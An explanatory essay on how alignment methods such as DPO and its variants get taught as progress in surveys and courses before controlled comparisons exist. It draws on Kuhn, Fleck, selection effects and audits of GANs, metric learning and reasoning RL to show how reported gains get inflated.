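# How alignment techniques get taught as progress before the evidence settles

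## What is taught, by whom, and when evidence counts as settled

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend, or to check whether it does. Researchers publish new techniques faster than anyone can compare them fairly, but people who write surveys, courses and textbooks still have to put them in some order. They often write a progress narrative, in which each method appears to fix a fault in the one before. *The Direct Preference Optimization Family*, a lesson in an online course, lists five successors to a 2023 technique called direct preference optimization (DPO), "each fixing a failure mode of DPO". In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained DPO and nineteen variants, including four of those five, under the same conditions. None of the variants did significantly better than DPO.

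### From paper to syllabus

A claim about a technique can pass through three kinds of writing before it reaches students. The first is a method paper, written for other researchers, which introduces the technique and argues that it works better than earlier ones. Machine learning researchers commonly post these papers on arXiv, a free online archive where moderators screen submissions but peer review isn't required.

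A survey sorts many method papers into families and often advises practitioners which methods to use. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), for example, recommends a DPO variant called SimPO as the default for most practitioners. Surveys now face a stricter check on arXiv than the papers they summarise. In October 2025, arXiv's computer science section announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that it would consider a survey only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted it. The Decoder reported that the section was responding to a surge of review articles that AI had probably written, and that ordinary research papers were exempt. But peer reviewers aren't expected to rerun the experiments a survey describes.

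Courses and textbooks prepare newcomers to work in a field. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, offers "a gentle introduction to the core methods" to readers who know some mathematics. A publisher may send a textbook out for review, but lecture slides usually need only the lecturer's approval and can appear very soon after the research they cover. The DPO paper appeared in May 2023. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 6*, which accompanies Lambert's textbook, people took until about that autumn to find the data and settings that made the method work. By spring 2024, Lambert (2024) had given Stanford students a lecture titled *Life after DPO*.

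### The vocabulary of comparison

DPO is a form of preference optimization, which trains a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompts, and people mark the answer they prefer in each pair. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments so that it can score any new answer. In reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, the language model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point, because optimizing too hard for the score can lead to answers that score well but that people dislike. Lambert explains that DPO optimizes the same objective without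 a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

To show that a new technique is better, researchers compare its scores with those of an older method, called the baseline. In Li's study, the baseline is plain DPO. The scores usually come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. Li mainly used GSM8K, whose test set holds 1,319 school mathematics problems, and counted only exact matches as correct. The marking rule can change a score greatly. One model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, and the usual measure of its size) scored 10.7% under the strict rule and 62.9% under a looser one, because many of its answers were in the wrong format.

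Tuning means choosing the settings of a training run, such as how far the model moves at each update. A method can lose a comparison because nobody tuned it properly, even if every method had the same settings. Li lists a single value, 0.1, for a setting called β, which controls how strongly the preferences influence the model. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which also compared SimPO with DPO, tried SimPO with β between 2 and 10, roughly the range in SimPO's own paper. SimPO's formula divides by the length of the answer, so a β of 0.1 has a much weaker effect there than in DPO. This may partly explain why SimPO did badly on Li's smaller models.

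Chance also affects scores, for instance through the order in which training examples arrive. A seed is the number that fixes such random choices, and repeating a run with different seeds shows how much the score varies by chance. Across five seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, plain DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. The best of nineteen variants averaged 53.9%, but anyone who tries that many should expect one to score well by luck. Li therefore required a p-value below 0.0026 for significance, instead of the customary 0.05, and the variant missed that threshold with 0.013. The variant may still be better, because five runs of each method can easily miss a real gain of a few points. Li also found a software fault that had made runs with different seeds come out identical, which would have hidden the role of chance entirely.

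A controlled comparison tests several methods with the same model, data, tuning effort and evaluation. Li's study comes close, with the reservation about tuning.

### When evidence counts as settled

One controlled comparison, however careful, cannot show which of two methods is better for every model and task. Evidence is settled when different groups have repeated controlled comparisons and their results agree closely enough to guide a choice. The evidence on DPO and SimPO, which are both widely taught, falls far short of this standard. In Li's experiments, SimPO trailed DPO by more than ten points at 1.5 billion parameters and led it by two at 7 billion. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* reported SimPO about one point behind DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over eleven benchmarks. With these results, it is premature to teach either that one method is better in general or that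 the two are equally good.

*A Social Psychological Model of Scientific Practices* (Jussim, Krosnick and colleagues, 2019) offers a stricter definition. It starts from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's idea that a fact is something so well confirmed that withholding provisional assent would be perverse, and it sets four conditions for "valid new knowledge" in psychology. Someone must find an effect. Independent researchers must try to replicate it in preregistered studies, meaning studies whose plans they registered in advance. Most of those attempts must succeed. Finally, preregistered meta-analyses, which pool the results of those studies, must still show the effect after correcting for bias in the literature. Hardly any findings met this standard in 2019. Jussim and colleagues knew of no published preregistered meta-analysis that drew only on preregistered studies, and they made an exception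 for older effects that researchers had reproduced many times. A lecturer deciding what to say about last year's methods cannot wait until all four conditions are met, but two of the requirements carry over well enough, that other people do the testing and that most of the tests agree.

Teaching that runs ahead of the evidence can go wrong in ways that are easy to confuse. The simplest is teaching something false, which only needs to be corrected. For example, elementary chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with defining the chemical element, but the historian of science Thomas Kuhn pointed out in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that Boyle was paraphrasing a traditional definition in order to argue that elements do not exist.

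A course can also teach a true claim with too much confidence. SimPO does beat DPO in some set-ups, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states that it "consistently outperforms DPO" and gives three reasons, including its correction for long-winded answers. The reasons may be good, but other comparisons have not consistently found the result they explain. Jussim and colleagues also warn that even when a finding is secure, its interpretation needs separate scrutiny. Covitt and Anderson (2022), in *Untangling Trustworthiness and Uncertainty in Science*, describe how the confidence builds up. Conclusions fill a small part of a typical journal article, and much of the rest deals with uncertainty, including error bars, limitations and questions for later studies. Textbooks leave most of that out. This does no harm for Newton's laws, which physicists stopped qualifying long ago, but for a method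 from last year it removes most of what a reader needed.

The hardest fault to spot is a ranking of methods that nobody has tested, because every sentence in such a lesson can be true. Each DPO variant may well address a real weakness in DPO, but only a comparison can show whether it works better overall. The online lesson asks students to state which failure each variant fixes, so they practise the sequence of repairs whether or not anyone has checked that the repaired methods do better. The same lesson does warn that all these methods can still over-optimize. Some sequences on a syllabus are harmless. Slides from Stanford CS224R (2026) go from instruction finetuning, which trains a model on example answers, to its limitations and then to preference training, and developers commonly run those two stages in that order. A list of rival methods looks the same on a slide, even if nobody has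 compared them. Corrections and other caveats won't fix an untested ranking, which needs an experiment or a plain statement that nobody has run one.

### Kuhn and Fleck on what textbooks do

Kuhn used Boyle to illustrate "a persistent tendency to make the history of science look linear or cumulative". Scientists write textbooks to teach the problems, data and theory that their community accepts at the time, and when a scientific revolution changes these, they have to rewrite the books. The new editions mention only the past work that looks like a contribution to present problems. Newton himself credited Galileo with a discovery about the force of gravity, although Galileo's discussion of falling bodies rarely mentions forces. Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory, and all of them show him interested from an early date in the problems he later became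 famous for solving. This picture of history can arise without anyone lying, because textbooks take up concepts and experiments one at a time. Kuhn had no objection to that as teaching, but it leaves students thinking that discoveries were added one by one, like bricks.

Kuhn thought scientific training was "narrow and rigid", more so than any other except perhaps orthodox theology, but also "immensely effective", and he did not want scientists to give it up. It works partly because of what he called exemplars, the solved problems that everyone in a field works through as a student. Science students regularly report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then could not do the exercises at the end. They lack the ability to see a new problem as similar to one they have already solved, and they gain it by solving problems. Researchers work in the same way. Galileo saw a ball rolling down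 one slope and up another as a kind of pendulum. Huygens then analysed a real pendulum as a collection of Galileo's idealised ones, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out the speed of water leaving an opening by treating the water like Huygens's pendulum. Scientists who share exemplars can stop arguing about first principles and get on with the details. They are poorly prepared to find a fresh approach when the field needs one, but Kuhn thought a community could tolerate this as long as some newcomer found one.

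This defence applies only partly to alignment courses. Kuhn had in mind textbooks written after a dispute has ended. While schools still compete, he wrote, evidence of progress is very hard to find except within each school. He also noted that students of history, philosophy and the social sciences constantly meet rival solutions and have to judge them for themselves. A lesson on DPO variants reads like a physics text, but the field it describes is closer to those subjects. *"Textbook Science" before and after Structure* (2024) identifies a related problem: teaching science as a system of rational conclusions obscures the role of historical accident when the rules do not dictate a choice. Exemplars carry over better to alignment courses, because the online lesson and Lambert's lecture both derive DPO from the RLHF objective, and a student who can do that has learned some mathematics that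 will hold whichever variant wins.

Mary Smyth offers a reply to Kuhn's charge of distortion. *Instructional Manuals of Boundary-Work*, an article about psychology textbooks, reports her view that textbook writers who remove context are taking part in science, since researchers also remove context whenever they simplify what they study. That seems right for a finding that many laboratories have confirmed, but it is less reassuring where the context was the only sign that the claim was tentative.

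Kuhn's account depends on revolutions, but a DPO variant can enter a syllabus without one. Ludwik Fleck, a microbiologist whose 1935 book Kuhn acknowledged as an inspiration, described a change that goes on all the time. Stuckey, Heering and colleagues (2014), in *The Philosophical Works of Ludwik Fleck and Their Potential Meaning*, set out his four categories of science: journal, handbook, textbook and popular. Journal science is what specialists write for one another, and it is still flexible and disputed. Handbook science, which Fleck called vademecum science, is the firmer knowledge of general experts, though it still includes proofs. Textbook science introduces novices to the field, and popular science gives the public a simpler, more certain version without the proofs. Harwood (1986), in *Ludwik Fleck and the Sociology of Knowledge*, stresses how much can change between journal and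 handbook. Specialists reject some claims and alter the meaning of others, occasionally so much that the people who first made them would not recognise them. The resulting consensus is temporary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwik Fleck* quotes Fleck as writing that the textbook "changes the subjective judgment of an author into a proven fact".

Method papers, surveys and courses correspond fairly well to Fleck's journal, handbook and textbook, but the timing differs. In Fleck's account, claims circulate among specialists before general experts select the useful ones and fit them together. The year between the first DPO paper and a Stanford lecture left little time for that.

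### Publishing a finding and canonizing it

Jussim and colleagues call this last stage canonization, the process by which people come to treat a published claim as established fact. They argue that it matters more than publication, because a finding that never becomes part of a field's accepted knowledge changes little in theory or practice. They distinguish four outcomes, based on whether a claim is valid or invalid and whether it is canonized or ignored.

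| | Canonized | Ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Valid finding | Ideal: theory and applications gain | Loss: the knowledge exists, but people overlook it |
| Invalid finding | Reign of error: effort, grants and interventions follow a mistake | Irrelevant: little harm done |

The paper's clear case of a reign of error is the once widespread belief about the role of stress in causing ulcers. The paper says findings enter psychology's canon of handbooks, annual reviews and major textbooks through some unknown mix of popularity, prestige, the right allies, a compelling story and validity, and that only validity has clear scientific merit. This is a judgment about psychology, and the paper presents most of the causal links in its wider model as hypotheses with very little evidence behind them, though other researchers had already modelled canonization mathematically. Still, a progress narrative supplies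 one part of that mix, a compelling story.

The grid sorts findings, which limits its use for syllabuses. A course that recommends SimPO will belong under "reign of error" if SimPO turns out to be worse than DPO for most purposes, and under "ideal" if it turns out to be better. But students can also learn a ranking of five variants that nobody has compared, and that ranking fits none of the four boxes because there is no finding behind it to be valid or invalid.

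## How a new method comes to look better than the old one

Most rankings of methods go back to tables in method papers, where the new method usually has the highest score. This can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a researcher has an idea for improving DPO. She spends two months tuning her method and an afternoon on plain DPO, because she knows that DPO works and only needs a number to compare with. Training runs cost money, so she trains each method once. She tests both on school mathematics, the task that gave her the idea. Her method wins by three points and she publishes. If it had lost, she would have moved on, and nobody outside her group would have known. Every number in her paper is correct, but another group that tunes DPO with the same care, repeats the runs and adds other tests may find a gain of half a point, or none.

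### The best of twenty equal methods

Luck is the easiest part of this to calculate. Suppose twenty methods are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. (Li measured 2.3 for DPO on a small model.) If someone runs each method once and the scores follow a bell curve, the highest will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean they all share, or about 3.7 points. If someone runs the winner again, its expected score is just that mean. This is a selection effect, in which a result chosen because it is high tends to be too high.

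Repeated runs reduce the effect, but slowly. The standard deviation of an average of n runs is 2/√n, so five runs per method bring it down to about 0.9, and the best average is still about 1.7 points too high. Getting the error below half a point takes 56 runs of each method. The table gives the expected error in points for other cases.

| Number of equally good methods | One run each | Five runs each | Ten runs each |
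|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Reporting the best of twenty results inflates the score by the same amount whether one group tried twenty versions of an idea or twenty groups tried one each and only the luckiest published. In the second case, nobody has done anything wrong, and no reader of the paper could detect the problem. Unequal tuning has a similar effect. A researcher who tries twenty settings of a new method and five of the baseline can expect the new method to lead by about 1.4 points even if the settings make no difference. In practice, settings often matter a great deal, so the method with more tries also gets a real improvement, but it comes from the extra tuning rather than the new idea.

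Researchers who train software agents by reinforcement learning encountered this problem early. Henderson and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, found that random seeds, settings and even the choice of codebase made it hard to reproduce the results of baseline algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes a test in which they ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and according to *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) the difference was statistically significant. All the papers that Henderson and colleagues reviewed, their own included, had used five seeds or fewer. There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split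 shows that this can happen but is little evidence of how often it does. *Let's Play Again* (2019) adds that researchers who select which seeds to report are making many comparisons at once, perhaps without realising it.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a more recent paper on training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, gives an idea of how many runs a language model may need. When the researchers trained one configuration three times with different seeds, its accuracy varied more than it had under any change of data or recipe they had tested, and they had to give up five conclusions they had already written down. They estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per condition to confirm their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points, because halving an effect roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. But the noise was confined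 to accuracy. All three models reasoned entirely in Greek, at average lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. A few runs may be enough to test alignment techniques that aim to change this kind of behaviour.

### Two audits of older fields

Two other parts of machine learning seemed to progress rapidly before anyone ran a large controlled comparison. One was generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images by training one network to produce them and another to tell them from real ones. By 2017 researchers had proposed many variants, which differed mainly in their loss, the formula minimised during training. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven of them on four image datasets. It used the same network design for all but one, tried 100 random settings of each variant on each dataset, and retrained the best setting 50 times with new seeds.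 It scored each variant by how far the statistics of its generated images were from those of real ones, so lower was better.

The ranking changed with the dataset. A variant called WGAN GP had the best score on photographs of faces, 30.0, and the worst on handwritten digits, 20.3, where plain WGAN scored 6.7. The ranking also changed with the number of runs. Lucic and colleagues resampled their 100 runs to estimate the best score someone would have reported after fewer runs, and found that a "bad" variant given many runs could beat a "good" one given few. A best score therefore means little unless the reader knows how many runs it took, and they recommended that authors report the whole distribution of scores.

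Lucic and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence of any variant consistently beating the non-saturating GAN, which dates from the first GAN paper. That conclusion is a little stronger than their results support. WGAN had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets, by only 0.1 on digits but by nearly 14 on faces. But good settings for the older method carried over from one dataset to another, while WGAN was more sensitive to its settings. Someone could reasonably have preferred WGAN if they had plenty of computing power to search for good settings, and the older method if they didn't.

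The audit used small images and essentially one network design, and Lucic and colleagues warned that larger differences might appear on harder data. *StudioGAN* (2022), a later benchmark whose software can rebuild 30 published GANs, found clear differences among newer, larger systems. For example, StyleGAN2 tended to produce more varied but lower-quality images than BigGAN, and it was harder to train on data with very different kinds of object. These systems differ in much more than their loss, so this finding is compatible with the earlier one. Still, a course that taught "all GANs are equal" after 2017 would also have needed correcting.

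The other field is metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search and face verification. Over about four years, researchers had reported large gains, often twice the accuracy of methods from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tested thirteen losses published between 2006 and 2019, plus one combination of a loss with a rule for choosing training pairs. They started every method from the same network, tuned each one automatically for 50 rounds on data kept apart from the test set, and then trained it ten times on each of three datasets.

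Tested in the same set-up, the methods showed little of the steep improvement that papers had reported. The contrastive loss of 2006 ranked a correct match first for 68.1% of bird pictures, more often than any newer method. On cars it scored 81.8%, against 85.5% for the best newer loss, and on products 73.1% against 76.2%. The newer losses had therefore gained three or four points on two of the three datasets, while many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss.

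Musgrave and colleagues found that some of the low scores for the old methods seem to come from a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a small part of the information in each batch of images. The paper also set the margin of another classic method, the triplet loss, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited these low numbers instead of running the old methods again, which made their own methods look like a bigger improvement.

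Other gains came from changes that had nothing to do with the loss. A widely cited 2017 paper built its method on the ResNet50 network and compared it with rivals built on GoogleNet. Before any training on the bird pictures, ResNet50 already scored 48.7% on them and GoogleNet 41.1%. In the code for a 2019 paper, the authors noted that freezing certain parameters added two points, but they left this out of the paper. In most papers, researchers also used test set scores to choose their settings or decide when to stop training, which introduced the same selection effect because the reported number was picked from many attempts.

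Musgrave and colleagues pointed out that if a paper's reported gain does not exist, its explanation of the gain must also be wrong. This matters more for teaching than the numbers do, because lecturers tend to pass on the explanation and leave out the table. But their audit, like Li's study of DPO variants, used some shared settings that did not suit every method. They gave every method a batch size of 32, and one loss, FastAP, did worse than most, but it caught up with the rest on the bird pictures with a batch size of 256.

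### Reasoning methods in 2025 and 2026

These lessons were well known by January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model trained partly by reinforcement learning to work through mathematics problems. Many groups then published variations on its training method. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) checked these groups' claims in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. A popular test was the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The version used had 30 questions, so one more correct answer raised a model's score by about 3.3 percentage points.

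"A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" tested nine already trained models. It ran each test twenty times, changing only the random seed that affects which words a model picks. Scores on small tests like AIME varied by 5 to 15 points. Running one model on five different computer clusters changed its AIME score by as much as 8 points, even when scores were averaged over several seeds. Papers in this area often reported a single run.

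Hochlehnert and colleagues next retested published models on AIME, using ten random seeds and the same software throughout. R1-Distill, a small model that had learned from R1's written solutions, scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. Developers had trained it further with reinforcement learning to make three models called OpenRS, and had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. In the retest, those three scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none of them significantly better than R1-Distill. DeepScaleR was the exception, scoring 37.0% and also beating R1-Distill on the 2025 AIME, by 30.3% to 22.3%. FastCuRL scored almost as well on the 2024 AIME (36.3%), but less of its lead carried over to 2025, and the team suspected that its developers had fitted it to the older questions.

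This can happen without anyone choosing a favourable benchmark on purpose. If a whole field measures itself on the same thirty questions, developers will keep the changes that raise that score. The audit does not show that reinforcement learning is useless for reasoning. On a 7-billion-parameter model without earlier instruction training, one method raised the score on 500 mathematics problems from 64.3% to 79.4%. But the model's own developers had reached 82.9% by other means, which readers would not learn from a paper that compared the method only with the starting model.

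The starting score can also be wrong. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning and found that most had reported scores for the untrained model well below its official or independently measured ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did under a proper test. One of the seven reported that random rewards raised a model's score on the 500 problems by 21.4 points, from about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% for the same model before training. Most of the apparent gain could therefore come from the model learning to give its answer in the expected format. But a better test might have raised the trained model's score too. Outsiders could not check this without the trained models, which Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to publish. Their analysis shows that the evidence was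 too weak to support the claim, but it does not show that the claim is false.

The choice of model also matters. Random rewards worked on Qwen models but often failed on Llama and OLMo, as the original paper acknowledged. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this and similar surprising results, such as the claim that training on one example can match training on a whole dataset. They found that the conclusions depended on the pairing of model and task. A group that works with one family of models could report such a result accurately and still mislead people who use another.

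*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which faults in shared software weakened the baseline. The standard recipe for a reasoning model has two stages. Developers first train it on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then use reinforcement learning (RL) to reward correct answers. Newer "mixed-policy" methods blend the two stages, and a number of papers reported that this worked better. Several of these papers used SFT baselines trained with software that relied on a library called DeepSpeed. To save memory, such software processes a batch of examples in pieces and should add up the corrections from all of them. A fault that entered DeepSpeed in September 2024 meant that, with one common option switched on, only the first piece counted. Training still ran and the model still improved, so nothing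 looked broken. The new methods ran on different software and were unaffected.

Limozin and colleagues repaired this fault and a smaller one that gave some examples too much weight. The SFT baseline rose from 48.3% to 54.0% on average, almost exactly the 53.8% they got from separately written software. Some baselines were weak for other reasons. The baseline in the paper on a method called SRFT was trained with a learning rate ten times lower than the others used, which lowered its score by about 5.5 points. In another paper, the baseline numbers were taken from an earlier paper, much as in metric learning.

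Repairing the baseline reversed the ranking of the old and new methods. The standard two-stage recipe averaged 57.0% on six mathematics tests, while SRFT, the best of five new mixed methods, had reported 53.2%. A shortened version of the standard recipe scored 55.6% with about half the computation of one of the mixed methods. On a Llama model the gap was 22.2 points, though three of the five scores in that comparison came from papers that had used a different prompt format.

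The audit also has gaps. Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the mixed methods, once each, and for one of them got 46.3% where the original paper reported 50.1%. SRFT still led on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5% to 59.9%. Nobody has tried adding a mixed stage after a properly trained SFT stage. The published comparisons have failed, but some of the ideas may still prove useful. The faults also matter for preference optimization, because they affect TRL and OpenRLHF, which many people use for RLHF and DPO.

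### How published results move belief

An inflated result does limited harm if later failures are also published. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model of what happens when many of those failures go unpublished. In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim, such as "method B beats method A", which is either true or false. The false-positive rate, a, is the chance that a test supports the claim when it is false. The false-negative rate, b, is the chance that a test fails to support the claim when it is true. Journals publish every positive result but only a share, r, of the negative ones. Readers update their belief by Bayes' rule after each publication, as if they were seeing every result.

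The arithmetic is simplest in log-odds. If people believe a claim with probability q, the log-odds are ln(q/(1−q)), so a belief of 50% has log-odds of zero. A true claim gives a positive result with probability 1−b and a false one with probability a. Each published positive result therefore adds ln((1−b)/a) to the log-odds, and each published negative result adds ln(b/(1−a)), which is less than zero. The log-odds follow a random walk, with one fixed step size up and another down, until they cross an upper threshold, where the community canonizes the claim, or a lower one, where it rejects the claim.

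To illustrate, take a = 0.05 and b = 0.2, which are conventional values in statistics. A positive result then adds ln 16, or 2.77, and a negative one subtracts 1.56. If the claim is false, 5% of tests come out positive and 95% negative, but readers see only a share r of the negatives. On average, each test moves the log-odds by

0.05 × 2.77 − r × 0.95 × 1.56.

Belief drifts towards the truth only if this is below zero, which requires r to be more than about 9%. If r is lower, further research makes people more confident in something false.

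The 9% figure depends on tests being as reliable as readers think. If the real false-positive rate is 20% and readers still assume 5%, each result moves their belief as much as before, but false positives are four times as common, and r has to exceed about 44%. Once the real rate passes 36%, belief in a false claim tends to rise even if journals publish every result. Method papers can easily be that unreliable. If two methods are equally good and a researcher runs each once and counts any lead as a win, the false-positive rate is 50%, before any advantage from tuning. Readers who discount small leads are safer, but the audits of metric learning and reasoning show that large leads can be spurious too.

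In Nissen and colleagues' model, true claims were nearly always accepted. With a false positive rate of 0.05, a false negative rate of 0.4 and a strict standard of evidence, false claims were likely to be accepted too, unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones. When the false positive rate was 0.25 and negative results were less than about 30% as likely to be published as positive ones, a stricter standard made a false claim more likely to be accepted. Meeting a stricter standard takes more published results, so the overall tendency toward acceptance is more likely to outweigh chance. People's initial beliefs made little difference unless tests were poor and the standard was lax.

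The best evidence they found on r came from medicine. Among 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 37 of the 38 positive ones were published as positive. Of the 24 negative ones, 3 were published as negative and another 5 were recast as positive. Three out of 24 is 12.5%, slightly above the 9% required in the illustration. But recasting a fifth of negative studies as positive raises an effective false-positive rate of 5% to about 25%, and the required r to almost 60%, well above 12.5%. Machine learning has no comparable register of experiments, so nobody knows what r is for alignment techniques. It could be lower for readers who rely on surveys, if these mostly cite successes.

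The model is too pessimistic in some respects. It assumes that research continues until people accept or reject a claim, but researchers often lose interest in methods that do not work for them. Nissen and colleagues also found that false claims were much less likely to be accepted if negative results became easier to publish as a claim gained acceptance, because a failure is then newsworthy. The audits of GANs, metric learning and reasoning fit that pattern. They attracted attention because the field believed the gains, although in metric learning this took years. The model also concerns modest claims that a dozen or two studies might settle, and excludes well-tested conclusions such as the link between smoking and cancer.

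The model is too optimistic for machine learning in one respect. It treats each test as an independent chance to be wrong, so errors tend to cancel out as tests accumulate. But when several papers copy the same wrong baseline number or use the same faulty library, they are all wrong in the same direction. Five papers that beat the same broken baseline provide little more evidence than one, but a reader in the model would count each in full.

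The model's first steps matter most for a new syllabus, because a lecturer who adds a method in the year it comes out usually has only one or two papers to go on, at least one of them by the inventors. Inventors seldom write a method paper about a method that lost, so the first published result is almost always positive. If belief starts at 50%, one positive paper multiplies the odds by 16 and raises belief to 94%. That already exceeds 90%, the lowest of the three acceptance thresholds that Nissen and colleagues compared (the others were 99% and 99.9%). A second positive paper raises it to 99.6%. By the same formulas, a reader who knew that only a tenth of negative results get published would reach only 74% after the first paper. If no negative results were ever published, that reader should stay at 50%, because a positive paper would eventually appear whether or not the claim was true.

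## How survey papers turn many results into one story

A newcomer who wants to understand preference optimization will probably start with a survey, because its authors have already read the method papers. Survey authors select papers, sort them into categories, restate each paper's claim in a sentence or two, and put those sentences in order. They can do all of this without running an experiment, and they can lose some of the original papers' qualifications at every step.

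Surveys favour successes because they can only choose among published methods. How they group those methods then decides which ones a reader will compare. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) groups papers by research question, such as what kind of feedback to train on or how to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses four different categories: data strategy, learning framework, constraint mechanism and model property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) pairs each variant with a limitation of DPO, such as KTO with the need for paired answers and IPO with overfitting to noisy labels. All of these schemes are sensible, but the guide's scheme also presents each variant as a repair to DPO.

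Surveys tend to restate results without their conditions. A method paper reports that its new method beat the paper's own DPO runs by so many points on a certain benchmark, with a certain model, data and settings. A survey entry often has room only for the method's name and main idea. *InSPO* (2025) is a method paper, but its related-work section amounts to a small survey. It says that a variant called R-DPO "adds explicit length regularization to prevent length exploitation". This tells the reader what R-DPO is for, but not how much it helped, on which models, or whether anything got worse.

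The benefit claimed for a technique can also change from one paper to another. DPO uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, to measure how far training has moved the model from where it began. ORPO doesn't use one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents this as a way to save memory. *MaPPO* (2025), another method paper, lists ORPO among variants that "further push performance" by removing the reference model or controlling the length of answers. Removing the reference model does save memory, but it may not improve the answers.

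Survey papers can create a story through the order in which they present results. Xiao and colleagues describe several weaknesses of DPO and then write that "consequently" researchers proposed improved versions, among them KTO, IPO, CPO, ORPO and SimPO. But they date IPO to 2023 and every study they cite for the weaknesses to 2024. Some of those studies may have circulated earlier, and the inventors of IPO had their own theoretical objection to DPO. Still, "consequently" makes work that overlapped in time look like a problem followed by its solution.

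### Who vouches for the gains

Xiao and colleagues also write that DPO "has been demonstrated stable, performant, and computationally lightweight". The three adjectives come from the abstract of the DPO paper, where the inventors describe their own method. The claim does have outside support here, since the survey also cites the KTO paper and a study by Ivison and colleagues. A few lines later, the survey cites the Ivison study again for finding that DPO does worse than online methods, which collect new answers from the model during training. Both statements can be true, since a good method can still do worse than one that needs more computation, but a reader who stopped at the first would miss the study's less favorable result.

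Outside researchers check the newer methods less, as shown by a small count covering every successor to DPO listed in the survey's introduction and the related-work sections of the two method papers.

| Passage | Successors listed | Entries stating a gain | Entries citing an independent comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction of Xiao and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Related work in *MaPPO* | 6 | 3 | 0 |
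| Related work in *InSPO* | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All eight entries in the first row count as gains because Xiao and colleagues call them "improved versions of DPO". Each of the eighteen entries cites only the paper that introduced the method. The sample is small, several methods appear more than once, and introductions leave little room for detail. Xiao and colleagues wrote in 2024, when there were probably few independent comparisons to cite. That excuse is weaker for *InSPO*, which appeared in December 2025, nine months after Liu and colleagues tested DPO variants on standard benchmarks for their survey.

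The evidence is skewed towards a story of progress. Xiao and colleagues cite people who did not invent DPO for its weaknesses, but cite the inventors of the repairs for the repairs. Writers of related-work sections have a further incentive to tell this story, because they have a new method to present. After listing its rivals, *MaPPO* argues that all DPO-style variants oversimplify the problem by relying on maximum likelihood, a standard way of fitting a model to data, and it presents a method designed to fix this.

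A survey of the whole field has less reason to rank rival methods than a narrower one. *AI Alignment* (2023), which aims to be "comprehensive yet beginner-friendly", divides the subject into forward alignment, which means training systems to be aligned, and backward alignment, which means gathering evidence about whether they are and governing them accordingly. Developers need both, so the division doesn't favor either. The abstract names no particular technique and claims no gain for one over another. But the survey's categories could still mislead a newcomer. It lists interpretability (making a system's workings understandable to people) both among its four goals for AI systems and among the methods for checking them. A newcomer could easily conclude that interpretability tools already give reliable evidence of alignment, which researchers have to establish for each tool.

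### What happens to papers after a review cites them

The best large study of how reviews change a field is *Creative Destruction* (2021), a sociology paper by McMahan and McFarland. They examined 5.9 million articles published in 1,155 journals between 1990 and 2016, in subjects from engineering to the humanities. They counted as reviews only the articles in the Annual Reviews journals, whose editors invite experts to sum up a field. About 9% of the 5.9 million articles had been cited in at least one of these reviews.

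They modelled how many citations each article received each year, excluding citations from the reviews themselves. Citations to most papers peak after about five years and then fall anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would mislead. The model therefore accounted for an article's age, as well as its journal, field and length. It also accounted for how often other authors cited the article alongside work that reviews had covered, to separate the effect of being reviewed from the effect of being the sort of paper that reviewers pick.

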